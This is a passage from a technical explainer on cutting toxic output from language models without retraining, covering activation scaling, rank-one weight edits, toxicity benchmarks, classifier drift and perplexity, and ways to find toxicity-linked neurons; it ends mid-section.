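# Reducing toxic output from language models without retraining: activation scaling and rank-one weight edits

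## What these methods change inside a model, and what counts as no retraining

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web, where it learns insults, slurs and threats along with grammar and facts. Toxic output is generated text that a specified classifier or human rater marks as rude, hateful, threatening or obscene, so some labels depend on the rater. Detoxification aims to make such output rarer while preserving the model's other abilities. Most detoxification methods train the model further. A smaller group avoids further training, either by reducing selected signals inside the network while it runs or by making a small calculated change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

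Toxic output does not require a hostile user. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave five pretrained models the openings of sentences from web text and drew 25 continuations of each. Even when the opening itself was harmless, the chance of at least one toxic continuation lay between 0.44 and 0.60, depending on the model. Those models are old, but newer ones have the same trouble before anyone tunes them to behave as assistants. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, measured average toxicity scores of 0.452 for Qwen3-8B-base and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. (They used a different classifier and prompts chosen to be difficult, so these figures do not line up with the 2020 ones.)

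The common remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the model further by gradient descent. This procedure repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, then makes that change. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, object that fine-tuning requires gathering suitable data and paying for extra training, and that it may make the model worse at other things. The training method most often used for comparison is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used 24,576 pairs of texts for DPO. Duan and colleagues used 2,000 pairs for DPO and 500 for their own weight edit. The other usual comparison is decoding-time control, which leaves the weights alone and changes how the program picks each next token, for instance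 by banning words. Some versions are slow. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 took 14 seconds per continuation with a method named PPLM, against 0.2 seconds without it.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which has 1,024 entries in GPT-2 Medium and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer adds two things to it. The attention block adds information drawn from earlier tokens in the text. The MLP layer (also "feed-forward" layer, or FFN) then adds a vector that it computes from the current token's stream alone. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, lightly adapted,

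$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)},$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the output embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. That gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because layers only ever add to the stream, one can ask what a single addition contributed, and the MLP layer comes apart particularly well. It consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function $f$ between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum over hidden units:

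$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $k_i$ is a vector from the first matrix and $v_i$ a vector from the second. Each $i$ is one neuron. Its value vector $v_i$ is fixed once training ends; its activation $m_i$ is a single number that changes with every token and sets how much of $v_i$ goes into the stream. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 such neurons, or 98,304 in all, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752. (Some papers count differently. Suau and colleagues treat each output of a linear layer, before the non-linearity, as a neuron.)

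Recent models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 use a gated MLP, most often the variant known as SwiGLU. It has a third matrix, and the activation becomes a product:

$$m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x),$$

with $w_i$ a row of the extra matrix and $f$ the SiLU function, $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The output is still a sum of activations times value vectors, so most of the reasoning carries over from GPT-2. What changes is the range of $m_i$. GPT-2's non-linearity never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron there can push hard in only one direction. In a gated layer the second factor can have either sign: if $k_i \cdot x = 2$ and $w_i \cdot x = -3$, then $m_i \approx 1.76 \times (-3) \approx -5.3$, and the neuron adds a large multiple of $-v_i$. This is no rare case. Yang and colleagues found that about half the neurons in three gated models had negative activations on average.

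### Reading a vector as a list of words

A value vector is a list of a thousand or more numbers, and inspecting them directly doesn't show whether the vector is related to abuse. The standard way to interpret it is to treat it as if it were the final residual stream, multiply it by the output embedding matrix, $r = E v_i$, and read off the highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues found a vector in GPT-2 whose top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another whose top tokens included "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". For toxic value vectors, the top tokens are swearwords and slurs.

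If $e_w$ is the row of $E$ for token $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies that token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. For example, if $e_w \cdot v_i = 0.5$ for some insult and the activation $m_i$ is 2, the factor is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. Halving the activation reduces the factor to $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$.

The reading is rough, though, because the formula leaves out normalisation steps and whatever later layers do with the vector. When Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled GPT-2 value vectors, 37% of the tokens fitted a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. The method therefore picks up something real, but the students found no concept for most tokens. The task is hard, so the true share is probably higher. A negative activation also reverses the ranking, because the tokens at the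 bottom for $v_i$ are at the top for $-v_i$. Duan and colleagues show that some vectors in Qwen3-0.6B-Base look harmless, with top tokens such as "heed" and "stable", but promote obscenities when their activation is negative. Anyone who looks for toxic neurons by reading only the top of the list will miss these vectors.

### Turning activations down, or editing the weights once

Once researchers can tell what a neuron does, they can try adjusting it. In an early attempt, Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that promote words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value, 3. The share of toxic continuations on difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

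Activation scaling damps neurons that respond more strongly to toxic text than to non-toxic text. To find them, one runs the model over a calibration set of labelled toxic and non-toxic texts and records how strongly each neuron responds. Whenever the model later generates text, each selected neuron's activation is multiplied by a factor between 0, which silences the neuron, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. In AurA, the method of Suau and colleagues, the calibration set holds 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, and neurons that better distinguish the two get smaller factors. The factors are the same for every prompt, so they also apply when the model writes something harmless, such as a recipe.

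A weight edit uses similar measurements to change a matrix once, before anyone uses the model. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) present ProFS, which compares the model's internal vectors for matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, extracts the directions along which they differ most, and removes those directions from the second matrix of the MLP layers. The result is a model file with the same architecture, which a user can swap in for the original. The two approaches overlap, since a user can also make AurA's damping permanent by scaling rows of a weight matrix and the matching bias terms.

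Weight edits differ in how much of a matrix they can alter, and the usual measure is rank: the number of columns that one cannot build out of the others. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind that is not all zeros. Every column is a multiple of a single column, so the whole matrix equals one column vector times one row vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0 & -1\\ 8 & 0 & -2\\ 12 & 0 & -3\end{pmatrix}.$$

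Multiplying this matrix by the input $(1, 5, 2)$ gives $(2, 4, 6)$. Any other input also gives a multiple of $(1, 2, 3)$, because the row vector determines only the multiple. Adding a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights therefore changes the layer's output along only one direction. The second MLP matrix in a GPT-2 Medium layer has about 4.2 million entries, but 5,120 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one edit to it. Removing several independent directions requires an edit of correspondingly higher rank.

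### Three grades of "retraining-free"

Papers use "training-free", "tuning-free" and "no extra training" for quite different procedures. Checking whether and where each one uses gradient descent helps distinguish them.

Under the strict definition, no gradient-based training happens anywhere. The method runs the model forwards over some text, records activations, and computes the change with a closed-form formula, which gives the answer directly instead of through iterative search. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "training-free" this way and excludes gradients even for auxiliary components such as a separate safety filter. AurA and ProFS both qualify, as does the method in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which scores each weight by its size times the difference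 in activation between paired instructions, then rescales the highest-scoring weights. That method targets instructed falsehood and instructed sexism, a narrower scope than toxic text in general. Strict methods still need labelled examples, but they need fewer and use them for measurement.

Methods in the middle grade run gradient descent on something small other than the model's weights. The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to change single facts, such as the city in which GPT places the Space Needle. ROME first averages the activations inside one MLP layer at the last token of the subject's name, which gives a "key" vector. With the weights fixed, it then uses gradient descent to find an output vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it at that token. Finally, a closed-form formula computes the weight change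 that makes the layer map the key to that output while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. The change has rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes it as $W' = W + u v^{\top}$, where the product of a column and a row is added to the old matrix. ROME does not carry over directly to toxicity, because it needs a named subject to attach the edit to. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that harmful requests often run over several sentences and have no clear subject.

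Probes are a borderline case. A probe is a small linear classifier, trained on a model's internal vectors, whose weights then serve as a toxic direction. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on about 560,000 labelled comments. The definition of Si and colleagues seems to rule this out, but the language model itself did not change, so the method fits best in the middle grade. The same paper also has a version that is strict by any standard. It uses no probe and instead subtracts the average embedding of five friendly words from that of five swearwords and insults.

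Some "knowledge editing" methods do not count as "no retraining". The best known for toxicity is DINM, by Wang and colleagues. It finds the layer where the model's internal vectors for a safe and an unsafe response are furthest apart, then adjusts that layer's second MLP matrix with a few steps of gradient descent on a single example. This is a very small amount of fine-tuning, although the paper describes it as "requiring no extra training".

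The distinction matters in practice because a method that takes gradient steps needs settings for them, such as the number of steps and the learning rate (step size). Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, ran DINM for 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. Unsafe answers to their 50 test prompts almost disappeared, but many of the replies counted as safe repeated the same word over and over. Stronger edits lowered measured toxicity further and produced more of this repetition. Dong and colleagues did not test closed-form edits, which have no learning rate but can have other settings. Duan and colleagues, for example, choose a toxicity threshold, the size of the subspace to remove, the layers to edit and the number of calibration pairs.

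## Measuring toxicity and language quality before changing anything

Choosing such settings requires measuring how often the model writes toxic text and how well it still handles language. Both measurements are needed because a model that outputs random characters would score low on toxicity but be unable to write coherent text. The choice of prompts, number of samples, classifier and reference text can change the results more than the edit does.

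### RealToxicityPrompts and its relatives

The usual test of toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored them with the Perspective API classifier, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. Scored on their own, 21,744 prompts were toxic (0.5 or higher) and 77,272 were non-toxic. The non-toxic prompts are not a sample of ordinary text, however. Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or higher, so over a third of the non-toxic prompts must come from toxic sentences.

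The classifier then scores each of the model's 25 continuations, which run to at most 20 tokens. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, two averages over the $n$ prompts summarise the result:

$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right].$$

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation. For the small GPT-2 model, EMT was 0.51 and TP was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still reports both statistics for a fine-tuned GPT2-XL.

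These metrics depend heavily on the number of draws. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 draws and 0.65 over 100. TP also compresses differences at the top of its range. If every continuation had the same independent chance $p$ of being toxic, TP would equal $1-(1-p)^{25}$, and a TP of 0.48 would need a $p$ of only 2.6%. (The true average is somewhat higher because real prompts differ.) Halving $p$ would cut TP by 42% on the non-toxic prompts, from 0.48 to 0.28, but by only 27% on the toxic ones, from 0.88 to 0.65.

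The toxic fraction is a simpler statistic, the share of all continuations that the classifier marks as toxic. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses it as its main toxicity figure, with five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. It gives much lower numbers than TP, so comparing one with the other is meaningless. Suau and colleagues report 0.379 for the unmodified Llama 2 on RTP and 0.380 for Mistral-7B. *Redefining Experts* (2025), by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, reports 11.13% and 9.89% for the same models and benchmark. Most likely, the first team counted prompts and the second counted single continuations, though differences in sampling may contribute to the gap.

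Many papers use only the hardest prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 from each of five unmodified models, and the "challenge subset" used in later work has 1,199. Many of these prompts are already toxic. Others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". The prompts were selected because five models from 2020 and earlier failed on them, so results on this subset are a stress test and weak evidence of how often a model is abusive in normal use.

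HONEST gives the model short template sentences about people of various identities and counts the completions that contain a term from HurtLex, a list of hurtful words. A word list cannot change unnoticed, but it misses insults made of ordinary words. RTP and HONEST can give different estimates of an intervention's effect. AurA, the activation-scaling method from Suau and colleagues, lowered Mistral-7B's RTP figure by 54% and its HONEST figure by 15%. PolygloToxicityPrompts, from 2024, extends the RTP design to 17 languages.

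### The scorer is part of the measurement

Hundreds of thousands of continuations are too many to read, so researchers use a classifier to decide which are toxic. For most of the past decade that classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It targets rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might drive people out of a discussion. Detoxification research needs to score machine-written text, where the classifier was less accurate in a small hand check. RTP reports that three of its authors agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2.

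The score is also harder to interpret than it looks. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised it on data split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, which no real collection resembles. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of such texts are toxic. They add that the service read only the first 501 characters of each input, which is a problem for long chat replies but not for 20-token continuations.

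Jigsaw also kept retraining the classifier, often without notice, which made it even harder to compare papers. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RTP prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, down from 21,744. (They describe this as a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.) When they rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, 24 places in the ranking changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring identical text also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%.

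Copying a baseline from an older publication while scoring a new method afresh therefore favors the new method. Keeping the old division of prompts can also skew results. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic on "toxic" prompts when the prompts kept their 2020 labels and only the continuations were rescored, because many of those prompts would no longer be labeled toxic.

The drift will end when Perspective shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and users who must migrate will get no direct help. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later classifiers can be compared with Perspective on those texts. But after the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score the outputs of a newly edited model, so new results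 won't be exactly comparable with published Perspective results.

Replacing the classifier will not remove its mistakes if the replacement was trained on the same labels. In the literature that Hartmann and colleagues review, Perspective produces false positives on African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and text by or about LGBTQIA+ people; in Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective can also flag counterspeech, which responds to abuse, and it often misses implicit hate. These errors can bias measurements of detoxification. If an edit makes a model avoid mentioning gay people, the model's toxicity score may fall even though the model is no less abusive and arguably worse.

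Suau and colleagues looked for a substitute by running several public classifiers and Perspective over the same texts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two classifiers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Classifier and training data | Texts marked toxic | Kappa with Perspective |
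|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 55.7% | – |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments 2018–2020 | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| BERT, OLID offensive-language data | 75.6% | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, 13 hate-speech datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 |
| BERT, MLMA hate-speech data | 87.8% | 0.12 |
| BERT, abusive tweets | 6.0% | 0.01 |

The same body of text can be rated 6% toxic by one classifier and 88% toxic by another. Part of this gap is justified, because hate speech against a group is a narrower category than rudeness, but a paper that reports only "toxicity" leaves unclear which of the two it measured.

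They settled on the RoBERTa classifier, which has an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it ranks a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one 98% of the time. AUROC doesn't show where to put the cut-off, and RoBERTa and Perspective have different cut-offs here. Given the shares in the table, chance agreement is about 0.49, so a kappa of 0.66 means that the two classifiers agree on roughly 83% of texts. Nearly all the remaining 17% must be texts that Perspective marks as toxic and RoBERTa does not.

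The evaluation is also circular, because the intervention and the classifier that scores it are fitted to the same labelling habits. Suau and colleagues say they checked that the scorer's training data did not overlap with the comments they used to find toxic neurons, but both sets come from Jigsaw collections, and both draw on the 2018 collection. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, has the same problem because its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions. They also warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

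Safety models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that judge a text against a written policy. Users can see and change the definition of toxicity, but two papers with different policies then measure different things under the same name. These models can also miss most toxic text when few false alarms are allowed. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, and found that it caught only 5.25% of toxic messages at a threshold that flagged one in a thousand harmless ones. The paper's own detector caught 42.54% at the same false-alarm rate.

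Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, used two safety evaluators to score the effects of activation scaling and rank-one edits across five language models and 90 configurations. They conclude that a single evaluator systematically underestimates toxicity. Wizwand's *Toxicity Reduction on Toxicity Evaluation Prompts* (2026) lists some of their results under the labels LG (presumably Llama Guard) and PG. For a Gemma model, the edit lowered the LG score from 0.4 to 0 and the PG score from 28.2 to 24.8, a 12% reduction. For a Qwen model, the LG score did not change, while the PG score fell from 44.8 to 38.2.

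These figures show that one evaluator can miss most of what another flags. The higher score may not be more accurate, since PG may raise more false alarms, and finding out would require human labels. Either way, an LG score of 0.4 leaves almost nothing for an edit to improve, so LG scores can't distinguish a good edit from a useless one on that model.

The same listing contains an edit to a Llama 3.2 model that reduces both scores to 0. The edit also raises the model's perplexity from 22 to 9,297, which means the model can barely predict English anymore.

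### Perplexity, and the text it is measured on

The perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, and their average is 1.50, so the perplexity is $e^{1.50}$, or about 4.47. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among four or five tokens. One bad prediction can dominate this measure. If an edit lowers only the third probability, from 0.1 to 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 25.

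Some papers report log perplexity, the average before exponentiation, which is 1.50 here. It makes changes easier to compare across models. When Suau and colleagues tuned competing methods, they allowed any setting that raised perplexity by less than 2 points, whatever the model. A 2-point rise is 7% for GPT2-XL, which starts at 29.07, and 32% for Mistral-7B, which starts at 6.24. In log perplexity, the rises are 0.07 and 0.28, so the limit allowed four times as much damage to Mistral-7B.

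The choice of text matters even more. Most papers measure perplexity on a fixed sample of Wikipedia, where it should not change. This detects severe damage well. But the model only has to predict the next token of human-written text, never to continue from its own mistakes, so a model that gets stuck in loops when generating text can still score well. Wikipedia also contains few of the jokes and arguments that an anti-toxicity edit is most likely to disrupt.

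Perplexity on the model's own output is meant to catch this, but repetition lowers it. The edited model writes some text, and usually a second, unedited model computes the perplexity. A loop of a single word might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, because the word is easy to guess after the first repeat. Its perplexity is 1.9, compared with 4.47 for the sensible example above. Low perplexity on generated text is a good sign only if someone has ruled out loops.

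On toxic text, higher perplexity is better, because it means the model assigns such text a lower probability. Suau and colleagues measured it on toxic comments from the Jigsaw collection. Falcon-7B showed the desired pattern with AurA, as perplexity on these comments rose from 171 to 312 while Wikipedia perplexity rose only from 9.0 to 9.5. For Llama 2, perplexity on the toxic comments rose far more, from 57 to about 3,850, and Wikipedia perplexity rose from 6.0 to 8.0. Yet toxic output on RTP fell by less for Llama 2 (a factor of 1.7) than for Falcon-7B (2.1). Perplexity on toxic text is evidently a poor guide to how much toxic text a model will write, so it can supplement a count of toxic outputs but can't replace it.

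### What perplexity leaves out

After an intervention, a model can predict Wikipedia text almost as well as before and still lose a skill. Zero-shot tasks, which include no worked examples, test for this. Suau and colleagues used five, covering physical and social common sense, trivia, truthfulness and story completion. Under AurA, Falcon-7B's average score fell modestly, from 50.4 to 48.0, but its TriviaQA score fell from 38.2 to 22.7. A gain of 5.4 points on TruthfulQA partly offset that drop in the average.

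Part of the TriviaQA loss comes from the scoring. The edited model tends to answer in full sentences, such as "The Orioles come from Baltimore", but the test accepts only the exact answer "Baltimore". Allowing partial matches reduces the loss from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still a lot for a change that barely affects perplexity.

Repetition needs its own check. A common one, which Meng and colleagues used for ROME, is n-gram entropy. It counts the pairs and triples of neighbouring words in a generated text and computes $-\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$, where $f(g)$ is the share of each pair or triple $g$. One word repeated ten times gives only one distinct pair, so the entropy is 0. Ten different words give nine distinct pairs and an entropy of about 3.2. Papers often call this measure "fluency", but ten different words drawn at random from a dictionary also score 3.2, so it works only alongside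 a measure that gives nonsense a worse score, such as perplexity.

Human readers notice both toxicity and poor language quality, along with other problems. Suau and colleagues gave seven models 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts each, and five annotators compared every pair of continuations with and without AurA. On average, they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases, more toxic in 14%, and no different in the rest. AurA therefore also reduces toxicity as judged by humans, although the difference was small for GPT2-XL, where the AurA version was less toxic in 28% of cases and more toxic in 23%.

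The coherence ratings are more worrying. Annotators found AurA's continuation less coherent with the prompt in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Mistral-7B the figures were 39% and 10%, even though its average on the zero-shot tasks had barely changed (57.3 to 57.2) and its perplexity had risen by only 0.72. For Llama 2 they were 50% and 7%. None of the automatic measures indicated this. However, human rating is slow, a hundred prompts per model is a small sample, and reading abuse all day harms the annotators.

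### Folding both measurements into one score

With so many numbers, a single one is tempting. Shaik and colleagues propose the TPH (Toxicity-Perplexity Harmonic) score. Let $T$ be the fraction of toxicity removed and $P$ the relative change in perplexity, so that a 58% rise is 0.58. TPH is the harmonic mean of $T$ and a quality term $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TPH} = \frac{2\,T\,Q}{T+Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+|P|}.$$

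On LLaMA-2, their method EigenShift, which shrinks selected components of the model's final weight matrix, lowers toxicity from 11.13% to 4.71% and raises perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. That gives $T \approx 0.58$, $P \approx 0.58$ and $Q = 1/1.58 \approx 0.63$, so TPH is 0.60. AurA removes more toxicity ($T \approx 0.68$), but in their tests it triples perplexity to 19.3, so $P \approx 2.10$, $Q \approx 0.32$ and TPH is 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a method that badly damages the model's language quality can't score well even if it removes a lot of toxicity.

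Suau and colleagues measured a perplexity of only 7.96 for AurA on the same model. With their figures for both toxicity and perplexity, AurA's TPH would be 0.54, so the score depends on whose measurements are used.

The formula is flawed because its absolute value treats a fall in perplexity as damage. In the GPT-2 XL results, AurA lowers perplexity from 22.14 to 20.64 and gets a $Q$ of 0.94, when no change would have given 1. The effect there is tiny, but an edit that halved perplexity would get the same penalty as one that raised it by 50%. Replacing $|P|$ with $\max(P, 0)$ would fix this.

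A deeper problem is that any single score fixes how much a loss of language quality counts against a reduction in toxicity, and TPH does not make this weighting explicit. A method that removes 43% of toxicity without raising perplexity scores 0.60, the same as one that removes all toxicity but raises perplexity by 133%. Someone building a writing tool or a chatbot for schools would hardly consider these results equivalent. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), a study of rewriting toxic sentences, has the same problem with its weighted mix of toxicity reduction and similarity to the original. It warns that the chosen weight does not equalise how widely the two parts vary, so a nominal 60:40 mix can behave quite differently in practice.

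Readers who use the published TPH figures should also recompute them, because some printed percentages do not follow from the raw values beside them:

| Model | Method | Toxicity, before → after | Printed reduction | Recomputed reduction | Printed TPH | Recomputed TPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | EigenShift | 11.13% → 4.71% | 57.47% | 57.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2 | AurA | 11.13% → 3.59% | 67.38% | 67.7% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
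| MPT | EigenShift | 11.13% → 2.33% | 79.07% | 79.1% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MPT | AurA | 11.13% → 2.83% | 99.75% | 74.6% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Falcon | EigenShift | 9.74% → 3.24% | 78.86% | 66.7% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | AurA | 9.74% → 2.91% | 70.81% | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On MPT the correction reverses the ranking. Shaik and colleagues present this as the one model where AurA matches EigenShift, but the raw values put EigenShift ahead, 0.88 to 0.81. The raw values may also contain an error, since MPT and LLaMA-2 have the same starting toxicity to two decimals. On Falcon the TPH scores are right, but the printed reduction of 78.86% seems to be EigenShift's TPH score copied into the wrong place. The corrected figure shows that AurA removed slightly more toxicity, and EigenShift's tiny lead in TPH comes entirely from its lower perplexity.

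### A minimum protocol

All this suggests a modest set of measurements to make on the unedited model first and then repeat after every change.

Researchers should score the same stored outputs with at least two classifiers trained on different labels. Pozzobon and colleagues advise publishing the generated texts and the date of scoring, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else open-weight classifiers with fixed versions. Researchers should also report the number of prompts and continuations, the threshold and the statistic. At a toxicity probability of 0.38, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 prompts but about 7 with 50, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

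A good evaluation measures perplexity on both neutral and toxic text, with each change given as a ratio or in logs. It also includes several capability tasks, reported separately because an average would have hidden Falcon's trouble with trivia. The generated text is checked for repetition, and people read some of it, including responses to prompts in dialect and prompts that mention minorities without abuse.

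A random control shows whether the choice of neurons or directions mattered. In five runs on MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons and found that perplexity got worse while toxicity stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the neurons they selected matter. The equivalent control for a weight edit is a change of the same rank and size in a random direction.

The last step is to vary the strength of the intervention and plot toxicity against perplexity, because a single setting can mislead in either direction. When Suau and colleagues silenced selected neurons in MPT-7B completely, toxicity fell at first, but beyond about 2,000 neurons it began to rise again along with perplexity. Plotting the whole curve for each method makes it possible to compare how much toxicity each leaves at the same perplexity.

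## Finding the neurons, layers and directions linked to toxicity

After measuring the baseline, the next step is to choose which parts of the model to change. Most neurons presumably have no special connection to toxicity. Nearly every method for finding the relevant parts runs the model on labelled text and identifies those that behave differently when the text is toxic. The methods differ in what they score and how much data they need, but all of them can pick out parts that respond to toxic text without causing the model to write it.

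### Ranking neurons by AUROC

Suau and colleagues test each neuron as if it were a small toxicity classifier:

1. Run the model over 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments and record each neuron's response to every token, before the non-linearity.
2. Keep only the highest response in each comment, which leaves 2,500 numbers per neuron.
3. Compute the AUROC of those numbers against the labels.
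4. Count the neuron as an expert if its AUROC is above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 2.4 and 0.7 on two toxic comments and 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 on three harmless ones. The toxic comment has the higher response in five of the six possible toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The procedure computes this score for every neuron in the linear layers outside the attention blocks. An earlier version of the method used average precision. For a neuron that doesn't distinguish toxic from harmless comments, average precision depends on the share of toxic comments (it would be about 0.2 for the dataset used here), while AUROC is 0.5 regardless of that share.

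Taking the maximum makes sense because a single slur can make a long comment toxic, and averaging over all tokens would dilute its effect. But a longer comment also gives every neuron more chances to reach a high value. If the toxic comments are longer or shorter than the others, neurons with no link to toxicity will score above or below 0.5.

Sampling error also lets some neurons pass the 0.5 cut-off by chance. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, the AUROC of a neuron that can't distinguish the two has a standard error of about 0.014. Half of these neurons will therefore score above 0.5, and about one in 40 will score above 0.528. A cut-off of 0.55 would exclude nearly all of them. AurA limits the harm by damping weak experts only slightly.

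The ranking also identifies only neurons whose response is higher on toxic text. In a gated MLP, a neuron can promote obscenities through a strongly negative activation. If its response is lower on toxic text, its AUROC will be below 0.5 and the method will not modify it.

### Subtracting average activations

A simpler approach is to run the model on toxic prompts and on neutral ones, average each neuron's activation over each set, and subtract. The difference can serve as a score for each neuron, and the length of the difference between a layer's two average vectors can serve as a score for that layer. This requires only a modest amount of data because the averages stabilize quickly. Beniwal and Singh use activation differences of this kind to select both layers and neurons, which they then suppress with one of two methods, Meow2X or TRNE.

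Raw differences in average activation can mislead because some neurons vary far more than others. For example, one neuron might average 0.9 on toxic prompts and 0.4 on neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while another averages 6.0 and 5.0, with a standard deviation of 4. The second has the larger difference, 1.0 against 0.5, but the first separates toxic from neutral prompts much better. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 2.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.57, so ranking by standardised difference and ranking by AUROC often select similar neurons. Raw differences can also mislead when comparing layers, because their activations differ in scale.

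With matched pairs of sentences, one can keep the whole difference vector for each pair and extract the main directions by singular value decomposition. Uppaal and colleagues do this with 500 pairs. Matching helps because the two sentences in a pair share much of their content, which largely cancels out in the subtraction.

### Comparing value vectors with a probe

A probe starts from a direction and works back to neurons. Yang and colleagues average a comment's final-layer residual stream over all its tokens, which gives one vector $\bar{x}$, and then fit a vector $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot \bar{x})$ predicts whether the comment is toxic ($\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability). The second step needs no text at all. It compares $w$ with every value vector in the model by cosine similarity,

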